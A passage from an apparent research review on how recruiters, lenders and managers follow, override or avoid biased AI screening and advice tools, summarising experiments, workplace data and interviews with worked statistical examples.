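so $q$ is 10%. The professionals behaved roughly as if they had copied the tool in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the other nine, and they did so with both tools. In their conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, call this algorithm aversion and not automation bias.

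When the researchers held the applicants' characteristics constant, a better grade still slightly raised the chance of being chosen, and grades from the fair tool had no more influence than grades from the generic tool. Human resources professionals rated their reliance on the tool at between 2.8 and 2.9 out of 4 on average, which is higher than this small effect suggests. People who reported more reliance did not follow the recommendations more often.

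Even without a tool to advise them, the professionals favoured some groups. With other characteristics equal, they chose a woman over a man about 54% of the time. German professionals chose an Italian over a German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time. But the regression behind these figures explains only 3% to 4% of the variation in choices.

It also shows that people's stated preferences are weak predictors of their choices. Before choosing, 51% of participants said they preferred male applicants, but participants as a group then favoured women. In the group without a tool, stated preferences about nationality had a small but significant effect on choices, while those about gender had almost none.

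Under selective adherence, preferences would matter more with a tool than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues compared the three groups and found that preferences had about the same influence in each, so $\delta$ in the formula above was close to zero. The professionals had preferences and mostly disregarded the advice, but there is no sign that they disregarded it *because* it conflicted with their preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their conference paper that people followed the generic tool more often when it agreed with them, which fits poorly with the finding that preferences mattered about equally in all groups.

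This null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. Even the strongest advice moved choices by only 5 points, so any difference between welcome and unwelcome advice can be at most a few points, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

### What the tools did to women and Italians

Even advice that people mostly ignored had some effect on who got chosen. Without a tool, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with both the fair tool and the generic one, and according to the conference paper, it became a preference for men with the generic tool. The later report's summary also describes a new bias against women with the generic tool, but according to its main analysis, the professionals only discriminated less against men. The claim of a new bias is weakly supported, because the grades for gender had at most a marginal influence on choices. The shift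 towards men was larger among male professionals than female ones.

The evidence for an effect on nationality is stronger. Users of the generic tool chose Italians less often, and the grades for nationality influenced their choices. The report is inconsistent about who changed more. In one passage it is Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone, and in another it is Germans. If the first passage is right, the tool had the most effect on people whose preferences it did not match, which is the opposite of selective adherence.

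The fair tool did not reduce German professionals' preference for German applicants. The tool did not use nationality, but the professionals could still see each applicant's nationality on the screen and continued to use it in their decisions.

Other studies disagree about the direction in the same way. Selten and colleagues, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found selective reliance among police officers, who followed AI advice more when it matched their intuitive professional judgement, though that judgement need not be a prejudice. Jussupow and colleagues found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory results, people who called the advice unimportant moved much further when it went against common stereotypes than when it fitted them.

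### Could a fair tool sharpen a prejudice?

Besides selective adherence, Gaudeul and colleagues tested Khan's argument that accurate advice from a fair tool can help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. The employer dislikes hiring women and will take one only if she is at least 2 points better. With a perfect tool, he sees that she leads by 1 point and hires the man. Without it, he has to estimate their quality, and he may mistakenly put her at 8 and him at 5 and hire her.

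To generalise the example, suppose that the employer's estimate of her lead is off by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, that her true lead is $L$, and that he demands a lead of $k$. Her chance is then

$$P(\text{woman hired})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $k=2$, her chances are as follows:

| Her true lead | No tool ($\sigma=2$) | Good tool ($\sigma=1$) | Perfect tool |
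|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 points | 69% | 84% | 100% |

When an employer is prejudiced against women, a more accurate tool helps a woman who is much better than the competing man but hurts one who is only slightly better. The employer's prejudice is unchanged and still outweighs her small advantage, but with less noise in the ratings, she loses every time instead of sometimes being chosen by chance.

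Like selective adherence, this argument predicts that preferences matter more when people have a tool. In the experiment they did not, which counts against both. But Khan's employer trusts the tool's measurements completely, while the professionals in the experiment barely used them. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a fair tool would be harmless when used by a prejudiced reviewer who believed its scores.

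### Whose interests the reviewer has in mind

Thirteen of the professionals later tried the tools again in interviews and explained their reasoning. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society, and they generally put their employer's view first. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. Someone who worked in finance asked whether the interviewer meant the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." That remark was about lending, but human resources interviewees also spoke of fitting candidates to company strategy.

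These remarks suggest another kind of selectivity. A recruiter with no dislike of Italians might accept a tool's low grades for them because she thinks her employer wants her to. Questions about her own attitudes would not reveal this. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They explain this by obedience to authority, which lets a person feel that someone else is responsible.

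The interviews cannot show that employers' interests drove behaviour in the experiment. The bonus represented those interests in the experiment, and the professionals mostly disregarded the tool that would have increased it. The interviewees were also a small group of volunteers, so their statements are better evidence of how professionals justify following biased advice than of how often they follow it. Several also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool.

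### What the freedom to override adds and removes

Whether it helps that a reviewer can overrule the tool depends on how her own choices compare with its recommendations, and on which recommendations she overrules. Suppose that she repeatedly chooses between two equally qualified candidates, one from group A and one from group B. On her own, she picks the candidate from group B 40% of the time. A fair tool recommends that candidate half the time and a biased one 20% of the time. The table shows how often the candidate from group B would be successful:

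| Who decides | Fair tool | Biased tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50% | 20% |
| Reviewer alone | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewer copies the tool in 8 of 10 choices | 48% | 24% |
| Reviewer copies the tool in 1 of 10 choices | 41% | 38% |
| Reviewer copies the tool only when it recommends A | 20% | 8% |

With the fair tool, every choice a reviewer makes herself brings back some of her own preference. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were close to the fourth row, which is why making the tool fair changed so little for Italian applicants judged by German professionals. But overriding also lets a reviewer use information the tool lacks. Interviewees believed they judged individual cases and soft qualities better than software could. The experiment did not test this belief, because the professionals had no information beyond the tool's.

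When the tool is biased against group B, overriding it helps B, but the reviewer's own prejudice limits how much. A reviewer who prefers group A and ignores the tool altogether still picks B only 40% of the time. An unprejudiced reviewer who did not rely on the tool would pick B 50% of the time. She may be able to correct some of the tool's bias without recognising it, as did the participants who raised Turkish applicants' scores.

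The reviewer in the last row shows selective adherence in its most extreme form. When she uses a fair tool, the outcome for group B is worse than either she or the tool would produce alone, because a candidate from group B must be chosen by both. The hiring experiments so far give little evidence that reviewers behave this way, but an employer could easily miss one who did. She would override 30% of the fair tool's recommendations, always at the expense of group B, while the reviewer in the fourth row would override 45%, in both directions, and would pick candidates from group B twice as often.

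## What users learn about a tool's errors from experience

A reviewer can override a biased tool often and still correct few of its mistakes. To override it in the right cases, she has to know which candidates it misjudges and whether it rejects suitable people or advances unsuitable ones. She may have to learn this by using the tool.

### Four numbers to learn

Suppose the tool rejects a woman whom the reviewer considers suitable. The reviewer needs to know how often she is right herself, and how often the tool is right *when it rejects a woman*. Call her own accuracy $a$ and the tool's $v$. If the two make their mistakes independently, and she recognises suitable and unsuitable applicants equally well, the odds that she is right about this woman are

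$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1-v}{v}$$

These odds are better than even when $a>v$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and time doesn't matter, she should override whenever she is right more often than recommendations of that kind are. A tool that judges men and women has four values of $v$, because its positive and negative recommendations can each be more reliable for one sex than for the other. A user can't work out any of these values from the tool's overall accuracy alone.

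### Why some error patterns are easier to learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a tool gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. The user's *mental model* is her own idea of where that line runs. If $x$ is a case and $h(x)$ the tool's recommendation, the two are

$$f:(x,h(x))\rightarrow\{\text{right},\text{wrong}\}\qquad\qquad m:x'\rightarrow\{\text{trust},\text{don't trust}\}$$

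where $x'$ stands for the features of the case that the user can see, which may differ from those the tool uses.

An error boundary is *parsimonious* if it has a short description, such as "wrong about applicants with foreign degrees". It is *stochastic* if the description only partly predicts the errors, for instance because the tool is right about some applicants with foreign degrees.

Bansal and colleagues tested both properties in a game on Mechanical Turk. Participants labeled objects on an assembly line as defective or not, with recommendations from a program named Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or click a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so participants couldn't judge the objects themselves and could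 make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One worker's record shows how slowly users can learn a tool's errors, even when the pattern is simple. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue circles, the worker made a mistake on a red one again, and worked out that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 rounds. A recruiter might similarly notice that a tool underrates mothers returning to work, but take much longer to see that it underrates anyone with a gap in their CV.

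Participants earned less when Marvin's errors followed two separate patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. As long as Marvin was always right outside the pattern, most participants eventually chose correctly, though they learned more slowly when Marvin was wrong in only 70% or 85% of the cases that fitted the pattern rather than all of them. When Marvin was wrong in 85% of the cases that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50% throughout.

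Participants in that last condition also had less to gain. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents a time when it was always right, but only

$$0.85\times4-0.15\times16=1\text{ cent}$$

on average when it was wrong 15% of the time. Some may have decided that learning the pattern wasn't worth the trouble. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter, so the published results probably overstate how well people learn.

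A biased screening tool usually makes mistakes about every group, but more often about some. If it is wrong about 10% of one group and 35% of another, the contrast is much weaker than the one most participants in Bansal and colleagues' study failed to learn. The errors may also look more random to the recruiter than they are. The pymetrics models, for example, scored how applicants played games, so a recruiter who sees only the applicants' CVs lacks the information that would explain the models' mistakes.

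The pattern of a tool's errors can also change. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate update can still make people perform worse if it errs in cases where they had learned to trust the old version. When a vendor replaces its language model, its customers' experience may therefore no longer apply. Experience may not even carry over between two vacancies at one employer, because pymetrics trained separate models for different roles. Researchers still know little about which patterns people can learn. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

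### Ten rounds with a biased lending tool

The objects in Bansal and colleagues' study had shapes and colours, but no social groups. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021) examined whether people adapt to a tool that is biased against a group of loan rather than job applicants when they use it repeatedly and learn the outcome each time.

The main comparison involved 63 business students at a US university. Each reviewed 100 real loan applications from the online lender LendingClub, ten per round. Half of the loans had gone well and half badly. The researchers randomly labelled 50 of the applicants "Purple" and 50 "Orange", so that participants would bring no prejudices about the groups. In each round, participants made their own decisions, then saw the AI's predictions and could revise. Finally, they saw their earnings, the outcomes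 of all ten loans, and how often they and the AI had been right.

For 28 students, the AI was 80% accurate and treated both groups alike. The other 35 had an AI that was biased against Purple applicants:

| Biased AI, 50 applicants per group | Purple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans: approved / rejected | 10 / 15 | 20 / 5 |
| Bad loans: approved / rejected | 5 / 20 | 15 / 10 |
| All predictions that were right | 60% | 60% |
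| Rejections that were right | 57% | 67% |
| Approvals that were right | 67% | 57% |
| Good loans that the AI rejected | 60% | 20% |
| Bad loans that the AI approved | 20% | 60% |

The AI was 60% accurate for both groups, so a participant who tracked only its accuracy for each group would have found no difference, even though the values of $v$ differ. A participant who is right 62% of the time on her own and wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should override the AI when she disagrees with its rejection of a Purple applicant or its approval of an Orange one, and otherwise accept its advice. If she were right only 55% of the time, she should always follow the AI, and at 70% she should never follow it. Knowing the direction of the bias therefore helps most when the user is about as accurate as the tool.

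These differences are hard to see, even with perfect feedback. After all ten rounds, a participant had seen 35 rejections of Purple applicants, 20 of them right, and 15 rejections of Orange applicants, 10 of them right. A standard test for the difference between two rates gives $z=0.63$, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The share of good loans that the AI rejected differs much more clearly between the two groups, with $z=2.89$. But to notice this, a participant would have had to count how many of the good loans the AI had rejected, and she had one minute per round to look at the results.

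### How much of the bias reached the decisions

Participants' decisions were less biased than the AI's, but more biased than those of participants with the fair AI:

| | Biased AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good loans rejected, Purple minus Orange: AI | 40 points | 0 points |
| Good loans rejected, Purple minus Orange: participants | 14 points | 6 points |
| Bad loans approved, Orange minus Purple: AI | 40 points | 0 points |
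| Bad loans approved, Orange minus Purple: participants | 16 points | 5 points |

The biased AI widened the first gap by about 8 points and the second by about 10, and both effects were statistically significant. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI's bias thus ended up in the final decisions. The bias increased approvals of bad Orange loans more than rejections of good Purple loans. Participants with the biased AI approved 40% of the bad Orange loans and rejected 34% of the good Purple ones, compared with 26% and 30% among those with the fair AI.

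Luong and colleagues contrast their study with two earlier experiments, by Rhue and by Vaccaro, in which participants got no feedback and biased advice made them more biased than they were alone. But Luong and colleagues had no group that worked without an AI, so they can't say whether their own participants would have been fairer alone. Their participants recorded decisions before seeing each prediction, which could help answer this, but Luong and colleagues don't analyse those decisions.

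### Did participants learn the bias?

Luong and colleagues measured learning by the profit that participants' approved loans made for the lender, compared with what the AI would have made alone. Over all participants, including nine in a side session with more time, people made $3,012 less than the AI per round in the first five rounds and $2,383 more in the last five. The published percentages also imply approximate starting points for the two main groups:

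| Profit per round compared with the AI alone | First five rounds | Last five rounds | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased AI | about −$1,600 | +$4,546 | about $6,150 |
| Fair AI | about −$5,850 | −$2,395 | about $3,450 |

The researchers conclude that people implicitly detected the bias and adapted to it. People with the biased AI improved more than people with the fair AI and ended up outperforming the AI they used. Their decisions also showed smaller gaps between the groups than the AI's did, and according to the paper, their advantage over it was larger in the later rounds. But people with the fair AI improved more than half as much, although they had no bias to learn. They may just have become better at judging loans.

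The choice of loans may also have contributed. Everyone appears to have seen the same ten loans in a given round, and average profits varied greatly from round to round. If the AI happened to do badly on the later loans, people would seem to have improved.

Participants could even have gained by becoming more cautious. On average, the group with the biased AI lost the lender about $22,900 per round, and the group with the fair AI lost about $17,200. Only approved loans counted towards profit, so rejecting every application would have reduced the loss to zero. Participants also had a personal incentive to be cautious. They earned 20 cents for each correct decision, lost 40 cents for approving a bad loan, and neither gained nor lost by rejecting a good one. Copying the biased AI on all 100 loans would have earned them $4, while rejecting everyone would have earned them $10. A participant who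 noticed only that approvals were risky could therefore have increased both their own pay and the lender's profit without learning anything about Purple and Orange applicants. The paper doesn't report how often people approved loans in early and late rounds, which would help to test this.

Few participants seem to have consciously recognised the bias, judging by the survey after the last round. Those with the biased AI reported trusting it 15% less than those with the fair AI trusted theirs (p < 0.01). But when the researchers asked whether the AI had treated all applicants equally, the groups gave similar answers, averaging 4.8 and 5.1 out of 7 (p = 0.4). Luong and colleagues read the lower trust as a sign that people sensed the bias. A simpler explanation is that the biased AI was right 60% of the time and the fair one 80%, and that participants saw these scores after every round.

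The same difference in accuracy affects every comparison between the two AIs, including profit. To isolate the effect of bias, the researchers would have needed a fair AI that was also only 60% accurate. They describe the sessions as pilots, and the sample was small. The nine students with extra time gave the biased AI a lower fairness rating of 4.1. This might mean that people need time to notice a bias, but the difference from the fair AI's rating was only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

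Luong and colleagues expect similar results with race, gender or religion in place of colours, because people paid for correct decisions have a reason to overcome their prejudices. That is possible, but colours are neutral labels, and a reviewer who already expects one group to do badly may be slower to notice that the tool underrates it.

### Users notice accuracy sooner than bias

Solans and colleagues varied accuracy and bias separately in their oil-drilling game. Participants quickly worked out how good the tool was. After the first click, users of the least accurate version chose cells about as far from its suggestions as random clicks would have been. Their opinions of the tool varied less with its accuracy than their behaviour did. Median acceptance in the exit survey differed by less than 5 points out of 40 between the most and least accurate versions. An employer that surveyed its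 recruiters could therefore fail to notice that they had already stopped using a tool.

Bias had small and inconsistent effects. When drilling in a forest carried a low environmental cost, participants scored 75 points per click with the tool that took the cost into account and 74 with the one that ignored it. When the cost was high, they scored 74 and 71, but this larger difference was not statistically significant, and the paper's discussion section reports it in the opposite direction. Participants also did not have to discover the bias themselves, because the researchers told them about it and the map showed which cells were forest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a recruiter would detect an undisclosed bias against a group.

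Users may need feedback even to learn how accurate an adviser is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss science and logic questions with a language model. The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

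In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, they switched to the model's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Students whose model had always been wrong knew it was unreliable, rating how often it gave incorrect information at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Many followed it anyway, perhaps because the final question was the one they had felt least sure about.

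Without feedback, the model's record no longer helped students decide whether to trust it. In Jones and colleagues' summary figures, the rate of successful persuasion after feedback was 67% for models that had been right and 21% for models that had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. These levels are not comparable with the 95% and 61% above because the experiments chose the final question in different ways. The students only had to learn whether one adviser was good or bad, whereas a recruiter would have to learn this separately for each group of candidates.

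Without feedback, people may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with the participant. When participants did not see the correct answers, their stated trust depended on agreement and not on accuracy, although changes in their confidence reflected both. A recruiter who underrates applicants with Turkish names could therefore come to trust a tool that also underrates them, because each rejection she agrees with would look to her like a correct decision.

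### When users choose whether to consult the tool

In most of these experiments, participants saw the recommendation whether they wanted it or not. At work, a recruiter may be able to choose whether to consult the tool for each candidate, and when she bypasses it, she gets no new evidence about its errors.

Suppose that the tool is right about 80% of group B and the recruiter about 70%. She consults it for three candidates from group B, learns the truth about each, and stops consulting it for that group if it was wrong at least twice. The chance of this is

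$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3\approx10\%$$

About one recruiter in ten will therefore give up a useful tool because it happened to make errors early on, and will never find out that this was a mistake. If the tool were right only 60% of the time, about 65% of recruiters would still use it after the first three candidates, but they would keep seeing its errors and could change their minds.

People may rely less on a tool after even one apparent mistake, as in algorithm aversion. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI advice sometimes contradicted a participant's strong belief and barely changed it. On the task after such an event, participants updated their beliefs in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. This evidence is only suggestive, because these events were concentrated among people who rarely changed their minds anyway.

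Workers in Snyder, Keppler and Leider's queue experiment and participants in the game with Marvin could choose whether to use the tool, but other designs make the decision to consult it easier to study. In ten rounds of the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants always saw one AI's advice and could see a second AI's by typing a code of 4 to 10 characters within 8 or 10 seconds. This separates people who did not want the advice from those who tried and failed to get it. In an employer's log, the two might look the same, because a recruiter who finds a system slow and one who distrusts it would both leave its recommendation unopened.

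One group of participants in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) saw no recommendation. They could click one button to see the AI's evidence for an option and another to see its evidence against, and the researchers could track when they clicked. A hiring version could test whether recruiters look for reasons to reject candidates from one group and reasons to accept candidates from another. Researchers could also make the AI's evidence worse for one group of candidates to see whether recruiters gradually stop consulting it for them.

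### Why hiring rarely provides this feedback

Luong and colleagues could tell participants how rejected applicants would have done because a lender had funded all 100 loans. An employer has no such record for the people it turned away.

To see what this hides, suppose that a hiring tool recommends 15 of 50 Purple applicants, and that the employer hires all 15 and finds that 10 do well. Two very different tools could produce this result:

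| 50 Purple applicants | Harsh tool | Accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended and hired | 15, of whom 10 suitable | 15, of whom 10 suitable |
| Rejected | 35, of whom 15 suitable | 35, of whom 2 suitable |
| False rejection rate | 60% | 17% |

The harsh tool has the same error rates for Purple applicants as Luong and colleagues' biased AI. The recruiter sees only the first row, which is the same for both tools, so she can't tell which one she has, however closely she studies the people she hired.

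The outcomes she does see may even mislead her. With the biased AI's error rates, 67% of recommended Purple applicants and 57% of recommended Orange applicants would do well. She might conclude that the tool works better for Purple applicants and check its advice about them less. But the higher success rate could mean that Purple applicants had to meet a higher standard to be recommended. It could also have a cause other than bias, such as more suitable people among the Purple applicants.

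The employer could find out whether the tool is harsh or accurate by admitting some rejected applicants at random, as Sarah Bana advises. Hiring 10 of the 35 rejected Purple applicants would usually be enough to tell. At least two would turn out to be suitable in more than 98% of such samples if the tool were harsh, but in only about 8% if it were accurate. However, the employer would hire about six unsuitable people if the tool were harsh, or about nine if it were accurate. Interviewing the ten would be cheaper, but an interview measures suitability less reliably than the job itself.

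A recruiter who pays attention only to the candidates she hires also collects evidence very slowly. If she hires ten people a year at the rates above, she will hire about three Purple candidates, of whom perhaps two do well, and seven Orange candidates, of whom perhaps four do well. She would need roughly 400 hires from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 67% and 57% with the usual significance test.

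The outcomes also arrive late. It may take a year to tell whether someone is good at a job, and by then the recruiter may have forgotten what the tool recommended, or the vendor may have changed the tool. Jones and colleagues give job applications as an example of a case where the outcome depends on many factors, which makes it hard to trace a failure to the AI's advice. If a new employee struggles, the recruiter can't easily tell whether the cause is a poor manager or a bad recommendation.

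Even a delay of a few minutes before results arrive can lead users to misjudge which part of a system failed. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. They decided once a minute how many aircraft to send where, in games of up to seven minutes. They changed their strategy more after a poor result than after a good one, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure or blamed the wrong adviser. The study was small and its task was very different from recruitment, but an employer whose screening system combines parts from different suppliers would have a similar problem working out which part had failed, and would wait months instead of minutes for outcomes.

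Recruiters get some feedback quickly, such as a hiring manager's opinion after an interview. If the manager has seen the tool's score for the candidate, that opinion may partly reflect the score, and the recruiter would count the same judgement twice. The employer could instead tell recruiters how the tool performs for different groups, an approach that *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls *behaviour descriptions*. But to describe the tool's false rejections, someone first has to find out how good the rejected applicants were.

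## When recruiters use, override or avoid screening tools at work

Recruiters at work have deadlines, company targets and colleagues who expect them to use the software. Workplace studies record decisions about real jobs, but the researchers usually can't control the conditions, so these studies are less useful than experiments for explaining why people follow or avoid a tool.

### Recruiters who could skip the list

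Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and contact about 23 of them on average. Since 2023, each search has opened with a list of 100 candidates that an AI model recommends. Recruiters can work through this list before they run their own searches, or ignore it. Ignoring the list comes close to bypassing it, although it still appears on the screen.

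In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Toine Bogers analyse 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 of them (37%). The researchers measure bias with a variant of the impact ratio, dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. For the AI alone, they calculate the ratio as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted.

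| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts they found afterwards by searching | 0.88 |

Women fared worst with the AI alone and best when recruiters used it and then searched for themselves, but the differences are small in practice. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, 23 contacts would include between 9 and 10 women with the AI alone, 10.3 with recruiters alone and 10.6 with both.

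The model may have learned its preference for men from decisions recruiters made when search results still showed names and photos. Jobindex has since removed these, so recruiters could not easily have balanced their selections by gender on purpose. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helped. When recruiters worked alone, the ratio was 0.69 for the candidates they saw in the search results and for those they clicked on, but 0.81 for those they contacted. However, the study did not measure how long anyone spent on a CV.

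These ratios compare how often recruiters contacted women and men, and don't measure whether those decisions were mistaken. They cover everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated female and male electricians alike. But women were also less likely to be contacted in 74 of 87 job categories, including childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs and the ratio was 0.73. For executive and board positions, the ratio was 1.39, in women's favour. The study does not split these figures by whether recruiters used the AI, so they don't show in which occupations the AI's list was most biased.

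Jobindex records how candidates responded when a recruiter contacted them, but not whom employers hired. Lists with a higher ratio for women received, if anything, slightly more positive responses, so there was no sign that better balance led to less suitable contacts.

### Did looking at the list first help?

The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's list first improved recruiters' later searches. The ratio for candidates found by searching was 0.88 when recruiters had looked at the list and 0.81 when they had not.

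The comparison is between recruiters who saw the list before searching and recruiters who never saw it. No one tested the opposite order, in which recruiters search first and then see the list. The later searches might also favour women more because recruiters had already contacted some of the obvious candidates from a list that leaned towards men, which may have left relatively more women to find. Counting all contacts is a fairer comparison, and gives 0.85 with the list and 0.81 without.

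Even that difference may come from the vacancies. Recruiters chose when to skip the list, often because of how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. The published averages imply that the AI's own top candidates had a ratio of about 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.68 for those where they skipped it. For the full list of 100, the ratios were about 0.66 and 0.61. No recruiter had influenced these lists, so the jobs themselves must have differed, and by about as much as the 0.04 that looking at the list seemed to add. (The paper's text gives this gain as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.)

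The ratio also rose over the 27 months for jobs where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses, but the pool of CVs or the mix of jobs may have changed instead. The ratio for the AI's recommendations in those jobs rose too, although nobody retrained the model.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* provides the most direct evidence that recruiters use a tool for some work and bypass it for other work, though they made this choice for each vacancy rather than each candidate. They may have done so to save time or because they expected the AI to do badly on certain jobs, but these explanations are inferences. The researchers did not record the reason for each skip or test whether the list was less accurate for the jobs that recruiters skipped.

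### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI, from ChatGPT to specialised tools that summarise interviews. Nearly all felt that they alone made the hiring decisions.

Their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One recruiter used an AI agent to screen CVs. It approved about 15% of applicants, and she said she could move them to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it. Another let a tool filter applicants and saw no need to double-check whom it removed, so she makes an error of omission if it wrongly rejects someone.

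The AI also influenced decisions before there were candidates to assess, because recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics. One team used a rubric that nobody had reviewed, and it contained an item that did not belong there and that the interviewers had not asked about. This led to inappropriate candidate rankings. A recruiter on such a team could override every recommendation and still be scoring candidates by criteria that the AI had generated.

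Summaries had a similar effect. One recruiter put AI summaries of interviews in the hiring manager's file and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. If a summary left out a candidate's best answer, the candidate would look weaker to the manager, who would have no recommendation to disagree with.

Some of the same professionals avoided AI for particular tasks, for reasons close to those in the worked examples:

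- **Accuracy.** One did not trust AI to screen applicants at all, and still searched for candidates by hand because this produced better ones.
- **Speed.** Another sometimes spent so long writing instructions for ChatGPT that she could have read the material and worked out the answer herself.

Recruiters did not always stop using a tool when it gave poor results. One said that when her AI-generated search terms weren't working, she sometimes fixed them herself but often tried the tool again later. Several recruiters also used AI because their employer had made it a company goal, or because they feared falling behind competitors.

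Recruiters had also grown suspicious of CVs that matched the job description too well, because they took this as a sign that AI had written them. Some looked for clues such as bold type, and several resorted to gut instinct or cultural fit. These judgements give them a reason to distrust one candidate's high match score and accept another's. Distrusting high scores could correct for a tool that overrates CVs written by ChatGPT, as both platforms did in Privacy International's tests, but it could also penalise applicants who simply fit the job. Relying on gut instinct also leaves room for the recruiter's own prejudices.

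At least one recruiter had not wanted to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew, but did so after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman and she did well in a take-home assessment. The recruiter took this as a sign that ChatGPT was unbiased, though one good hire cannot establish that.

In these interviews, some recruiters said they avoid AI for whole tasks when it seems slow or inaccurate. Surati and colleagues did not watch them work, so there is no record of whether they skipped the tool for particular candidates. The researchers also recruited only people who had used generative AI in hiring, which excludes anyone who had refused it altogether. Of the 560 people they contacted in their main recruitment round, 19 took part.

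Other researchers have begun to study how managers judge the algorithm itself. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) introduce the term *meta-algorithmic judgment* to understand how recruiting managers respond to screening tools, and study how it relates to diversity at a large company with many sites. A manager who thinks "this score is probably too low for someone with her background" is making such a judgment.

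### Managers who overrode a job test

The interviews don't show whether recruiters were right to avoid the tools. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used personnel records to study what happens after managers override a recommendation. Fifteen firms had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to call-centre or data-entry work. The test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and fit for the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers could still hire whomever they liked.

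On average, workers stayed about 25% longer in their jobs when firms hired with the test than without it. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

An *exception* means hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red one while a green or yellow one does. The researchers count every such pair and divide by the largest number of pairs that the manager could have produced:

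$$\text{exception rate}=\frac{Y_{\text{hired}}\,G_{\text{not}}+R_{\text{hired}}\,(G_{\text{not}}+Y_{\text{not}})}{\text{maximum possible}}$$

Here $G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants whom the manager hired or did not hire. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs, and a manager hires two greens, one yellow and one red. The yellow hire passes over 8 greens, and the red hire passes over 8 greens and 4 yellows, which makes 20 pairs. Hiring four reds would have made 4 × 15 = 60 pairs, so her exception rate is 20/60, or 33%. The average in the study was 22%.

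Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with about 6% to 7% less time in the job, even among managers at the same location. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions.

Hoffman and colleagues also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of all hires. Output was no higher among workers hired by managers who made more exceptions, so these managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

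### Why some overrides may still have been right

A manager can have two reasons to make an exception. She may know something good about the applicant that the test missed, or she may like him for reasons that don't matter to the firm. In the researchers' model, her payoff from hiring applicant $i$ is

$$U_i=(1-k)\,a_i+k\,b_i$$

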